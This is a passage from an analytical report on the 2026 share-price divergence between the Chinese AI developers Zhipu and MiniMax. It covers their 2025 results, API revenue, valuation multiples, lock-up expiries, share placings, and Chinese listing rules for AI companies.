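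| 18 March, mid-afternoon | 748.50 | 1,326 | 0.8 |
| 29 May | 1,595 | 840 | 2.7 |
| 12 June | 1,097 | 396 | 3.9 |
| 15 June | 1,457 | About 424 | 4.9 |
| 18 June | About 2,094 | 497.60 | 6.0 |
| 22 June | 2,410 | 616.50 | 5.6 |
| 26 June | 2,046 | 427 | 6.8 |

The last column assumes 445.8 million Zhipu shares and 313.7 million MiniMax shares from February onwards. The MiniMax share count is calculated from the market value of HK$263.5 billion in China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

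Zhipu's value relative to MiniMax's more than tripled between 18 March and 29 May. It rose another 46% in the two weeks to 12 June, when both shares were falling, and 41% in the ten days after that, when both were rising. Events in June can therefore explain only the later part of the divergence.

### The 2025 results

MiniMax published its annual results on 2 March and Zhipu on 31 March. The figures below come from MiniMax's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) and Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

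| 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724.3 million yuan | US$79.0 million |
| Growth in revenue | 132% | 159% |
| Gross margin (2024 in brackets) | 41.0% (56.3%) | 25.4% (12.2%) |
| Research and development | 3,180 million yuan | US$252.8 million |
| Net loss | 4,718 million yuan | US$1,872 million |
| Adjusted loss | 3,182 million yuan | US$250.9 million |
| Adjusted loss divided by revenue | 4.4 | 3.2 |

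MiniMax's large net loss included a US$1,590 million accounting entry for preferred shares. Its revenue more than doubled while its adjusted loss grew by only 3%, partly because it cut selling and distribution costs by 40%. Its shares closed 9.1% higher the next day, according to Yicai's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*.

MiniMax had the better year on most of these measures. Zhipu also missed analysts' average forecasts of 756 million yuan in revenue and a net loss of 3.76 billion yuan (China Daily, 2026). The gross margin of its largest business, on-premises installations, fell from 66.0% to 48.8% because the company put more resources into serving each customer. Anyone who had seen only the companies' annual accounts would probably have expected MiniMax's shares to do better.

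Zhipu's cloud business improved much faster than the totals suggest. Its revenue rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to about 161 million in the second. Its gross margin for the year was 18.9%, whereas in 2024 it had barely covered its direct costs. Managers told investors that ARR from the company's application programming interface (API), through which developers call its models from their own software, had reached US$250 million in March 2026. That was 60 times the level of a year earlier, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026), a translated record of the results call. The starting point was therefore only about US$4 million, but US$250 million is still about nine times the cloud business's revenue for all of 2025.

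Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026), a commentary published the same evening, called everything other than this figure "secondary". Investors had long worried that customers would not renew on-premises projects, and fast-growing API income gave investors a different business to value. The timing of the share price rise fits this explanation, as Zhipu's shares ended March at about HK$694, below their price on 18 March, and rose 130% over the following two months.

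MiniMax was growing quickly too. Its ARR passed US$150 million in February, after doubling in two months, according to 林. Its revenue from developers and businesses tripled in 2025 to US$26.0 million, a third of the company's total revenue. Zhipu's lead in ARR was much smaller than the gap that later opened between the two companies' market values.

### Customers and prices

Huxiu argues that Zhipu, unlike MiniMax, had become hard to replace. Zhipu's customers in finance, energy and government want to keep their data on their own machines and use a supplier that foreign sanctions cannot cut off. Zhipu's installations on customers' machines brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, 102% more than in 2024. MiniMax earned 67% of its revenue from consumer products and 73% of its revenue outside mainland China. Huxiu thinks larger companies could match those products or subsidise competing ones, and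 that Western governments could restrict Chinese apps.

These risks are reasonable to consider, but they cannot explain the timing, because Zhipu had the same kind of customers in January, when investors valued MiniMax at nearly twice as much. MiniMax's foreign consumers probably counted in its favour then. On the results call, Zhipu's managers also described APIs as the main source of revenue and margin for the next two to three years. They described installations partly as a way to win customers who would later buy model use directly.

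Pricing is better evidence. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% between the end of 2025 and March, and its coding subscription price by 30% in February. API use still grew by 400% in the first quarter, according to Huxiu. Managers said they did not have enough computing power to meet demand. Olivia Xu, an analyst at JPMorgan, took this as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability, China Daily reported.

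林 doubts this. The price increases coincided with a craze for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that uses a lot of model time, and many developers abroad turned to Chinese models because they were cheap. 林 argues that Chinese suppliers raised prices together because their costs were rising, and that customers could always switch. Zhipu also linked the shortage of computing power to OpenClaw in its results announcement. One quarter of rising prices during a shortage cannot show whether customers would stay once rivals had spare capacity.

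MiniMax's attempt to charge more went badly. On 1 June it released M3, an open-weight model for coding and other work, at about twice the price of its predecessor, M2.7. About a week later it announced a permanent 50% cut, which brought the price back to roughly M2.7's level. On 1 June it also switched from billing per use to billing by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. GMT8 Press' *HK Stock Market Move* reported that users objected.

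The reversal suggests that customers did not think M3 was worth twice as much as M2.7. It may well have contributed to MiniMax's steeper fall in early June. But MiniMax had lost more than a third of its value before M3 came out.

### The access cut-off and GLM-5.2

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, or 5:21 a.m. on Saturday 13 June in China.

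Zhipu announced that afternoon that it was opening GLM-5.2, its newest model, to everyone with a coding subscription. In a message, Tang Jie set the release for 5:21 p.m., exactly twelve hours after Anthropic received the order, and called the restrictions on frontier models "deeply regrettable". One commenter in aloknnikhil's forum thread, which reproduces the message, noted that Zhipu had no benchmark results ready and suspected that it had brought the release forward. API access and the downloadable model were due the following week.

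GLM-5.2 was good enough to make the offer credible. It scored 1,595 on Code Arena, where people compare coding models without knowing which is which, and ranked behind only Fable 5, which nobody could use. GLM-5.2 also ran on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese designers, according to Huxiu, so further American restrictions were less likely to interrupt it.

When trading resumed on Monday 15 June, Zhipu rose as much as 48% and closed 32.8% higher (Chang, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*). MiniMax rose 7% despite a downgrade that day. According to AASTOCKS, JPMorgan cut MiniMax to neutral and raised its target price for Zhipu, so the weekend's news does not explain all of the difference between the two.

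Between 12 and 22 June, Zhipu's shares rose 120% and MiniMax's rose 56%. MiniMax's rise suggests that investors expected the cut-off to help Chinese developers generally, and Zhipu most. Zhipu's market value grew by about HK$585 billion, roughly 300 times its ARR in March and far more than a few weeks of extra subscriptions could be worth. Buyers must have expected lasting demand from customers who no longer trusted American suppliers, or expected other buyers to pay even more for the shares.

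The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic message quoted by Willison (2026). By 26 June, Zhipu's share price had already fallen 15% from its 22 June close.

### Zhipu at 500 times ARR

Huxiu calculated that Zhipu's market value of HK$1 trillion was about 500 times its ARR of 1.7 billion yuan. That is correct for a value of exactly HK$1 trillion, which was 511 times ARR at the exchange rates used in two other reports. Caixin converted HK$1 trillion to US$128 billion (HK$7.81 to the dollar), and Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit* (2026) converted 1 trillion yuan to US$147.2 billion on 30 June (6.79 yuan to the dollar). At those rates, one yuan was worth about HK$1.15, making Zhipu's ARR HK$1.96 billion.

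Zhipu was worth more than that on 22 June. The table shows its value at the close and at the day's high, divided by three measures of income.

| Zhipu's market value | In US dollars | API ARR, March 2026 | API ARR plus 2025 on-premises revenue | Total 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HK$1 trillion | 128 billion | 510 times | 390 times | 1,200 times |
| HK$1.07 trillion (close) | 138 billion | 550 times | 420 times | 1,290 times |
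| HK$1.33 trillion (high) | 170 billion | 680 times | 520 times | 1,600 times |

The figure of 500 divides the value of the whole company by the income of one part of it. Adding the previous year's on-premises revenue, about US$79 million, gives a fairer multiple of around 420 at the close. The ARR was also three months old by then, and if it had doubled since March, the multiple of API ARR would have been about 275. Even that is far above the multiples Huxiu calculated from the latest valuations and ARR of OpenAI (34) and Anthropic (22).

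Huxiu also estimated that if Zhipu's market value stayed the same and its ARR doubled every year, its valuation multiple would fall to 30 times ARR in about five years and 20 times in six. The correct answers are slightly over four years and just under five. Shareholders would earn nothing in that time, and the calculation ignores any new shares the company might sell.

MiniMax's market value of about HK$193 billion was around 165 times its February ARR. Zhipu's market value was 5.6 times as large as MiniMax's, while its ARR was about 1.7 times as large, or 2.2 times with on-premises revenue included. In proportional terms, Zhipu's higher income therefore accounts for less than half of the gap in market value. The rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of Zhipu's income.

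### Business quality, scarcity or too few shares

Lee's *From scarcity to execution* argues that scarcity mattered more than business performance, citing UBS analyst Xiong Wei's observation that investors worldwide had very few listed language model developers to choose from. This helps explain why both shares rose so far between January and March and why they often jumped on the same afternoon. It does not explain why they diverged, because MiniMax was just as scarce as Zhipu. The two companies also announced plans within a day of each other for second listings in Shanghai, according to TMTPost's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*.

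The free float also cannot explain why one price rose and the other fell, because neither company's float changed much between February and June. It could make each move much larger. Lee and Huxiu count about 11.7 million freely tradable Zhipu shares, but that appears to leave out the 5.6 million over-allotment shares issued in February. Including them brings the total to about 17.4 million, or 3.9% of the company. The same calculation for MiniMax gives about 17 million shares, or 5.5%.

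There are signs that it did. In mid-March about 3.3 million Zhipu shares, nearly a fifth of the float, changed hands on an average day, according to Google Finance's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*. The price rose 42.7% on 20 February and fell 22.8% on the next trading day. Sceptics also had little influence, because few holders had shares to lend for short selling, in which traders borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Short sales were 1.9% of trading in Zhipu on 16 June and 5.5% in MiniMax, compared with about 20% in the bank HSBC, according to AASTOCKS.

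In late May, Zhipu's shares cost HK$1,595, more than the price target of any of the eleven analysts tracked by Stock Analysis. Their average rating was "buy", but their average target was HK$1,072 and their highest was HK$1,299. Some targets were probably out of date. 林 values AI companies that define how the whole industry builds models at 50 to 100 times sales, but puts Zhipu in a lower group worth 10 to 20 times.

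Business news best explains the direction of the gap from April onwards, since the main change was in Zhipu's API income. Scarcity and the small float better explain how a company with US$250 million of ARR could be worth US$138 billion. MiniMax's fall in early June may also reflect fear that many more of its shares would soon be on the market. Huxiu expected 46% of MiniMax's shares to become sellable on 9 July, against less than 6% of Zhipu's a day earlier. Investors who expected heavy selling had good reason to sell their MiniMax shares beforehand, whatever they thought of M3.

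Later evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. At its March rate, Zhipu's API business would bring in about 425 million yuan a quarter, more than twice its cloud revenue for all of 2025. Audited API revenue well below that rate would weaken the business explanation. If scarcity was the main support for the share prices, both should fall when another model developer approaches a listing, even if the two companies' sales hold up. If the main support was the small number of tradable shares, prices should fall as more shares become tradable and stay lower even without bad business news.

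The first result favoured the supply explanation for MiniMax. *Hong Kong Stocks Lose Momentum* (Aliyah, 2026) reported that on 9 July MiniMax's shares fell about 20% while Zhipu's rose more than 10%. But that one day cannot settle the matter, because MiniMax had the larger batch of new shares and had also just cut its prices. A recovery in its shares after the early investors finished selling would point to supply, while a lasting fall would probably mean that investors had changed their minds about the business.

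## The 2026 rules on where Chinese AI companies may incorporate and list

Chinese authorities changed the conditions for AI listings twice in the first half of 2026. By March the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) was pressing companies registered abroad to become mainland companies before listing in Hong Kong. In June the Shanghai exchange opened a route onto its STAR Market for unprofitable developers of large models. Zhipu was already a mainland company, so both changes suited it. MiniMax had listed as a Cayman Islands company two months before the pressure became public, but that registration became an obstacle when it tried to add a Shanghai listing.

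### The pressure on offshore holding structures

The restriction became public on 17 March, when unnamed people described it in Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026). They said regulators had discouraged applications from red-chip companies and told some to change their structure before applying, but had not banned them. Later that month, the CSRC confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their offshore structures, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

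The CSRC appears to have instructed applicants individually, without publishing a rule. Since March 2023, a Chinese business has had to file with the CSRC before listing in Hong Kong, even if its parent company is registered abroad. The CSRC can therefore ask why an applicant needs an offshore parent and withhold clearance until it is satisfied. Particle.news' *CSRC Restricts Red‑Chip Hong Kong IPOs*, a brief summary of press coverage, mentions an industry memo about applicants that had to switch to H shares and counts five red-chip filings that the CSRC had cleared since December.

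The pressure also affected companies outside AI. Red-chip applicants waiting for clearance on 20 March included a grocery chain, a hotpot chain and a cosmetics brand, according to ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*.

The number of companies the change affects is harder to determine. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that only 28 of 470 filings since the system began, or 6%, came from companies with a variable interest entity (VIE). In a VIE, the offshore parent controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it. Many other red-chip companies own their Chinese business outright. A fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that China approved in 2025 involved offshore holdings of some kind, according to the law firm Han Kun, cited in Khaleej Times' *Hong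 Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*. That is about 26 companies in one year, so the 6% figure understates how common offshore structures were.

The reported official aims are closer oversight of share sales abroad (The Standard's *China restricts overseas incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs*), less opaque ownership and lower compliance risk. Advisers quoted by ION Analytics suspected that the change was also meant to keep American funds out of strategic industries and slow the flow of capital out of China. The law firm Withers discusses the change alongside the Chinese government's decision on 27 April to block Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots. The timing makes a connection plausible, but the CSRC was also questioning restaurants and grocers, which suggests that AI was not its only concern.

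### Moving a company onshore, and the cost to foreign shareholders

Foreign funds usually hold preferred shares in the Cayman parent. Moving the company onshore means replacing these with shares in the Chinese business, generally in five steps:

1. The founders and investors agree how many shares in the Chinese company each offshore stake is worth. They also renegotiate the investors' special rights, such as the right to make the company buy back their shares.
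2. The investors exchange their stakes. In a common arrangement, the Cayman parent buys back their shares and they invest the money in the Chinese company. The payments cross the border in both directions, need foreign exchange registration and can create a tax bill.
3. The company ends any VIE contracts and removes the Cayman parent from the chain of ownership.
4. The Chinese company converts into a joint-stock company, the legal form that can sell shares to the public.
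5. The company files with the CSRC and applies to list H shares in Hong Kong.

StepFun, a Shanghai model developer that hoped to list by the end of 2026, converted its main company on 3 April. Caixin estimates that fully unwinding an overseas holding company takes six to twelve months, before any regulatory review. MiniMax took about seven months from its first application to its first day of trading, so moving onshore could double the time a company takes to list. Experts told The Standard that some companies might abandon their IPOs because of the expense. Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot also unwound its overseas holding company.

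Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities and Futures Professional Association told Khaleej Times that foreign shareholders would face mainland exchange controls when taking money out, and a 12-month lock-up after the listing. Many of MiniMax's early investors could sell after six months, which probably explains much of why MiniMax had a far larger batch of shares coming out of lock-up in July than Zhipu did. A longer lock-up exposes early investors to any fall in the price, but it protects IPO buyers from early selling.

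Some shareholders may wait even longer. A mainland company's shares can trade in Hong Kong only if they are H shares, and converting other shares into H shares requires a further CSRC filing. Zhipu, whose legal name is now Z.AI Co., Ltd., reported 224.5 million unlisted shares, or 46% of the company, in its monthly return for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026).

Moving onshore also has advantages for a company with Chinese state investors. StepFun's backers included several state-linked funds, which need official approval to hold investments abroad. If they own the Chinese company directly, they avoid the approval process, and regulators can trace the ownership more easily. The regulators' case for moving onshore is strongest for companies like StepFun, which had raised so much money inside China that an offshore parent served little purpose.

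The case for dismantling a VIE structure is weaker for a company funded mainly from abroad. VIEs exist because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in fields such as internet and telecoms services, and it is unclear how those limits apply to large language models. A company that ends its VIE contracts may therefore have to show that its foreign investors can legally own its shares directly. In April, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies not to dismantle their structures merely because of market sentiment, Caixin reported. The firm recommended that they first consider where they did business, how their data moved and whether they exported technology.

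### Guideline No. 10 and the STAR Market's fifth standard

A company needs to meet only one of the STAR Market's several listing standards. The fifth standard requires neither profit nor revenue. An applicant needs an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, according to Shen, in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. It must also have a large potential market, results that show progress and official approval for its main product.

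This standard dates from 2019, and for years only drug developers listed under it. There were 20 of them by mid-2025, according to *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了*, a news report reposted by 智谱资讯 (2026). A drug developer could show progress by getting permission for a mid-stage clinical trial, but an AI company had no equivalent. In June 2025 the CSRC extended the standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and the low-altitude economy, which includes drones, but it did not settle what an AI company had to show.

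Guideline No. 10 settled that question for large models. CSRC chairman Wu Qing announced the extension on 17 June 2026, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange issued the guideline (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*) the same day. It has 15 articles, and the table gives the main conditions.

| Subject | What the applicant must have | What it must disclose or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Business | A main business in developing its own large models, or in model services or applications | How the business fits national technology strategy |
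| Technology | A clear technical lead and major research results, or the leading role in a key national AI project | Model size, ability, robustness and safety; rankings in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year |
| Progress | At least one large model already launched and in large-scale use | Numbers of users or devices, recent model calls, download rankings, use in real businesses |
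| Standing | A prominent, highly ranked position in the industry | Whether experienced professional investors own shares |
| Commercial prospects | A large market and a definite plan for earning money | The risks of failed research and of weak sales |
| Compliance | Official approvals, and compliance with security, privacy and intellectual property rules | Its record of compliance |

The approvals include any registration a model needs before the public can use it. A company with business abroad must also follow China's rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders.

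The guideline sets no minimum figures for users, model calls or rankings, so the exchange has wide discretion. Hong Kong's Chapter 18C sets numerical thresholds for market value, revenue and research spending. Discretion is useful because a good evaluation score can become ordinary within months, but it makes the exchange's decisions harder to predict. Rankings are also an imperfect test because developers can tune a model for a known evaluation.

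The official argument for the guideline is that developers must keep paying for research, computing and specialists long before they earn a profit. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's drafting note, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号——人工智能大模型企业适用科创板第五套上市标准》起草说明*, also cites China's new five-year plan, which calls for developing general-purpose and industry-specific models together. The news report reposted by 智谱资讯 gives OpenAI as an example of this spending. OpenAI reportedly had about US$13 billion of revenue in 2025 and about US$34 billion of costs, so it would have failed a profit test.

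A second official argument is less convincing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026) treats large-scale use of a model as strong validation that its business model is viable. But such use shows that people want the model at its current price, which may be zero or, as with Zhipu's cloud business in early 2025, below cost. The guidelines partly address this by asking for a commercial plan, though a plan is much weaker evidence of viability than a profit.

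### Zhipu's application

Zhipu began preparing to list in Shanghai before the guideline. Before applying to list, a Chinese company goes through "tutoring", in which a securities firm checks its records and trains its directors, and the CSRC's local office then inspects the results. Zhipu registered for tutoring in April 2025, withdrew that filing, and registered again in February 2026, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu Files New IPO Registration Guidance* (2026).

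On 1 June Zhipu announced that its board had approved a plan to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. The company planned to spend 12 billion on its general-purpose models, 2 billion on the platform that sells access to them, and 1 billion on working capital, according to Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). The 12 billion yuan would cover nearly four years of research at the 2025 rate of spending, but that spending was rising quickly.

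Zhipu, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology, proposed to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million A shares. Its Hong Kong shares closed at HK$1,660 on 17 June. If the A shares sold at the same price, Zhipu would need to sell about 10.4 million of them to raise 15 billion yuan, or 2.3% of its shares after the issue. In January it had sold an 8.5% stake for about a quarter as much money. If it issued the maximum number of A shares, Zhipu could still raise the full 15 billion yuan at about HK$445 a share.

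Zhipu's tutoring reached the inspection stage on 17 June, the day the guideline came out. Huxiu wrote that this had taken 11 days from registration, compared with months for most companies, and treated it as a sign that the listing was going smoothly. But Zhipu had already been preparing under its February registration and an earlier one, so the preparation took longer than 11 days in total.

On its public record, Zhipu looked like a strong candidate for the fifth standard. It developed its own models, GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena, and the company was worth about 640 billion yuan, some 160 times the minimum. However, it may not have needed the guideline, because the STAR Market's fourth standard also has no profit test. That standard requires an expected market value of 3 billion yuan and annual revenue of 300 million yuan, less than half of Zhipu's 2025 revenue. The guideline matters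 more to developers with little revenue. *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (字母榜, 2026) called it tailor-made for DeepSeek, which reportedly plans a mainland listing.

Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June. On 7 July, a day before the cornerstone investors' lock-up ended, Zhipu denied reports that it had withdrawn from the process and said that its pre-listing tutoring was complete (魏, 2026, *撤回A股上市辅导备案？*). The next step was to apply to the exchange.

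Zhipu's A shares were not trading at the end of November 2026. The company's monthly return lists only H shares and unlisted shares, so the Shanghai offer had no final price or size by then. The latest confirmed step is that Zhipu completed its pre-listing tutoring.

The delay has not left Zhipu short of money. It raised HK$31.4 billion in its July placing, nearly twice the planned Shanghai amount. The monthly return also shows 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds, which holders may exchange for shares. A Shanghai listing would still give Zhipu access to different investors. 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑧'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까*, reports a market view that Zhipu wants to use both global investors in Hong Kong and mainland investors in Shanghai to raise its value.

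### MiniMax's eligibility test

A company registered abroad can list in Shanghai without moving onshore. The exchange's draft review rules allow qualifying red-chip companies to apply to list either shares or depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares held elsewhere. But a red-chip company that already trades abroad must pass an extra test from a CSRC notice of 2020. According to Huxiu, MiniMax had two ways to pass:

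- a market value of at least 200 billion yuan; or
- a market value of at least 20 billion yuan, with internationally leading technology of its own and an advantage over its competitors.

At the exchange rate of June 2026, 200 billion yuan was about HK$230 billion, or HK$733 per MiniMax share. The company was above that level on 29 May, at about 229 billion yuan, but two weeks later it was worth about 108 billion. After the rebound on 22 June it was worth about 168 billion, though Huxiu's estimate was about 150 billion. The company's value might be judged on an average over several months instead of one day's price, and that average would include the high prices of the spring.

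MiniMax easily met the 20 billion yuan minimum, but it then had to convince the CSRC that its technology was internationally leading. Huxiu thought the outcome was very uncertain, particularly after MiniMax halved the price of M3. MiniMax could cite its models and foreign customers as evidence, but "internationally leading" has no fixed threshold, and the company had strong competitors in China.

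Huxiu also described a vicious circle in which a lower share price makes a Shanghai listing less likely, which lowers the price further. This may have contributed to MiniMax's fall, but the effect was probably not strong in June, because the shares rebounded between 12 and 22 June while the company stayed below the 200 billion yuan threshold.

MiniMax had registered for tutoring but had not reached the inspection as of late June, when the progress of its application was last reported. Moving onshore would remove the special test, but it would be much harder for MiniMax than for a private company, which can negotiate with a few dozen investors. MiniMax would have to exchange or buy out the shares of everyone who bought them on the Hong Kong exchange.

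## July and August 2026: more shares reach the market and prices fall

In the second week of July 2026, the first large lock-ups at Zhipu and MiniMax ended, and both companies sold new shares. By the middle of the month, investors could trade more than three times as many Zhipu shares as in June and more than eleven times as many MiniMax shares. Zhipu's price fell from HK$1,825 on 8 July to HK$1,107 on 17 July, the day Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. It traded below HK$1,000 for part of 18 August.

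### The lock-up schedule

Zhipu's eleven cornerstone investors could sell their 25.7 million shares, or 5.76% of the company, from 8 July. Nearly half of these shares belonged to a fund linked to the state-owned Beijing Financial Holdings, according to Huxiu. Huxiu lists no other Zhipu lock-up ending in 2026. About 178 million more H shares should become sellable in January 2027, when the 12-month lock-up on Zhipu's pre-IPO shareholders ends.

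MiniMax's first lock-ups ended a day later. In March the company had earned enough revenue to leave Chapter 18C's pre-commercial category, which brought some lock-ups forward. MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* gives 8 July as the new end date for miHoYo, with 17.9 million shares, and the venture firm IDG, with 7.8 million. Both had also agreed to voluntary lock-ups, so some of their shares may have stayed locked longer. Yan Junjie and the three other executive directors, whose stakes and options came to 29% of the company, cannot sell until 8 January 2027.

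In June Huxiu expected 46.44% of MiniMax's shares to come out of lock-up in July and another 12.44% in October, taking the free float to about 65%. Adding the July shares to the roughly 5% that investors could already trade gives a July float of about 52%. The article's summary gives 46.44% as the whole float after July, but that doesn't fit its October total. The March filing is consistent with the 52% figure but can't confirm it, because it covers only some holders. With 29% of the company locked until January, the float could not exceed 71% in October.

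新浪财富汇's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水？* (2026) quotes two other estimates of MiniMax's July release, 48.9% and nearly 60%. The higher estimate cannot be right if another 12% was due in October, because all the portions of the company's shares would then add up to more than 100%.

Huxiu forecast that Zhipu's float would stay under 10%. The end of the lock-up took it to 9.7%, but Zhipu's share placing raised it to 13.5% within a week. The MiniMax figures below rely on Huxiu's percentages.

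| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Free float in June | 17.4 million shares (3.9%) | About 17 million (5.5%) |
| Released from lock-up | 25.7 million on 8 July | About 146 million on 9 July |
| New shares from the placing | 19.8 million on 13 July | 35.6 million on 14 July |
| Free float afterwards | About 63 million (13.5%) | About 198 million (57%) |
| Release expected in October | None | About 39 million |
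| Free float after October | 13.5% | About 68% |

The two July releases were worth similar amounts, about HK$41 billion at Zhipu's close on 7 July and HK$43 billion at MiniMax's close on 9 July. But MiniMax was a much smaller company, so its release made nearly half of its shares available for sale.

The two companies also had different kinds of shareholders. According to Huxiu, Zhipu's state-linked investor was unlikely to sell, while most of MiniMax's investors were financial investors who would want to take their profits. 香港商報's *智譜折讓13%配股集資314億 股價再升一成* (2026) reports that several of Zhipu's cornerstone investors said they would keep their shares. Such statements are weak evidence, because anyone whose shares are worth nearly 14 times what they paid has a reason to support the price. Alibaba still had an 11.36% interest in MiniMax in late August.

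### Zhipu's placing

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on the day the cornerstone investors became free to sell, from HK$1,610 to HK$1,825. The Hang Seng Index gained nearly 3% that day, and Zhipu had just denied, in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026), that it had withdrawn from the process for a Shanghai listing. The rise suggests that there was no rush to sell the extra shares, but given these other possible causes, it does not show that investors welcomed them.

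That evening, terms began to circulate for a Zhipu placing of 19.78 million new H shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, according to 东方财富网's *智谱通过配售发行1980万股H股* (2026). Zhipu signed the agreement before trading began on 9 July, with the price set at HK$1,588, the bottom of the range. That was 12.99% below the previous close and 6.72% below the average of the last five closes, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026) reported that Zhipu completed the sale on 13 July with at least six buyers.

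Zhipu raised HK$31.41 billion (about US$4 billion). Linklaters (2026), which advised the company, called the share sale by far the year's largest in Asia's technology and AI sector. Costs came to only HK$36 million, or 0.1% of the amount raised, but Zhipu sold the shares at a discount. At the previous day's closing price, they would have brought in another HK$4.7 billion, nearly as much as Zhipu's whole IPO.

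| | January IPO, with over-allotment | July placing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 43.0 million | 19.78 million |
| Price | HK$116.20 | HK$1,588 |
| Part of the enlarged company | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| Net proceeds | HK$4.90 billion | HK$31.37 billion |

Zhipu raised 6.4 times as much as in January by selling a stake less than half the size. A shareholder with 1% of the company before the placing had 0.96% afterwards. Shareholders did not vote separately on the sale, because in June they had authorised the board to issue up to 20% more shares. The placing used less than a quarter of that allowance.

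The company gave three uses for the money:

- research, including staff, rented computing and the repayment of loans taken out for computing;
- business expansion, investments and acquisitions;
- working capital and general purposes.

The company did not say how much would go to each use, whereas the January prospectus had set percentages. It expects to spend all the money by the end of 2027. That works out at about HK$1.8 billion a month, nearly six times its monthly research spending in 2025, though some of it may go on acquisitions.

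Zhipu had spent almost 94% of its IPO proceeds by 30 June. In January, the research portion alone had looked like enough for ten months. Zhipu's costs were clearly rising much faster than its prospectus had suggested, but it was not necessarily about to run out of cash, because it had other funds before the IPO.

The market responded favourably at first. Zhipu's shares rose 22% to HK$2,222 on the morning of 9 July, but by 2:19 p.m. they were at HK$1,888, up only 3%, according to 东方财富网's *下半年新模型竞赛启动前，智谱授权配售新H股募资* (2026). Some reports quoted the larger gains from the morning.

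### MiniMax's fall on 9 July and its own placing

MiniMax's shares closed at HK$297.40 on 9 July, the first day its early investors could sell. That was about 20% below the previous close, but only 13% below the average of the previous four closes, because the shares had risen just before the lock-up ended.

This is the best evidence that new supply lowered a price. Iluvatar CoreX, the chip company that listed on the same day as Zhipu, also had a lock-up end that week and announced a placing on 9 July at a 15% discount. Its shares rose 7.8% that morning (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). Investors were evidently still willing to buy Chinese AI shares, and Zhipu and Iluvatar rose after their lock-ups ended, while MiniMax, which had by far the largest release, fell. The comparison is imperfect because MiniMax had recently had to halve the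 price of its M3 model, and traders who had just seen two placings may have guessed that MiniMax would announce one too.

The next morning, MiniMax announced a placing of 35.6 million class A shares at HK$268, which was 9.89% below the previous close and 19.54% below the five-day average (*根据一般授权配售35,600,000新A类股份*, 2026). The company also sold HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which pay no interest, fall due in 2027 and convert into shares at HK$335 each.

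The placing raised HK$9.54 billion before costs and closed on 14 July, and the bond sale closed two days later, according to MiniMax's *根据一般授权完成配售35,600,000股新A类股份* (2026). Together they raised almost three times as much as the January IPO. The placing shares were 10.19% of the enlarged company, more than twice the proportion that Zhipu sold, but they raised less than a third as much as Zhipu did. Converting all the bonds into shares would dilute existing shareholders further.

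MiniMax may instead have to repay the bonds. Its shares closed at HK$216 on 17 July and would have to rise 55% from there before converting the bonds was worthwhile. Unless the shares recover, MiniMax will probably have to repay HK$6.5 billion in 2027, by which time it plans to have spent most of the money it raised.

MiniMax will spend about 80% of the net proceeds on computing infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027, according to its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular sent to shareholders on 26 August. This would add US$92.6 million a month, more than four times the company's average monthly research spending in 2025. Some of the money will go to Alibaba, which is both a shareholder and a supplier. MiniMax spent US$75.6 million on Alibaba's cloud services in the first half of 2026, as much as in all of 2025,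 and asked to raise the full-year limit on this spending from US$115 million to US$300 million.

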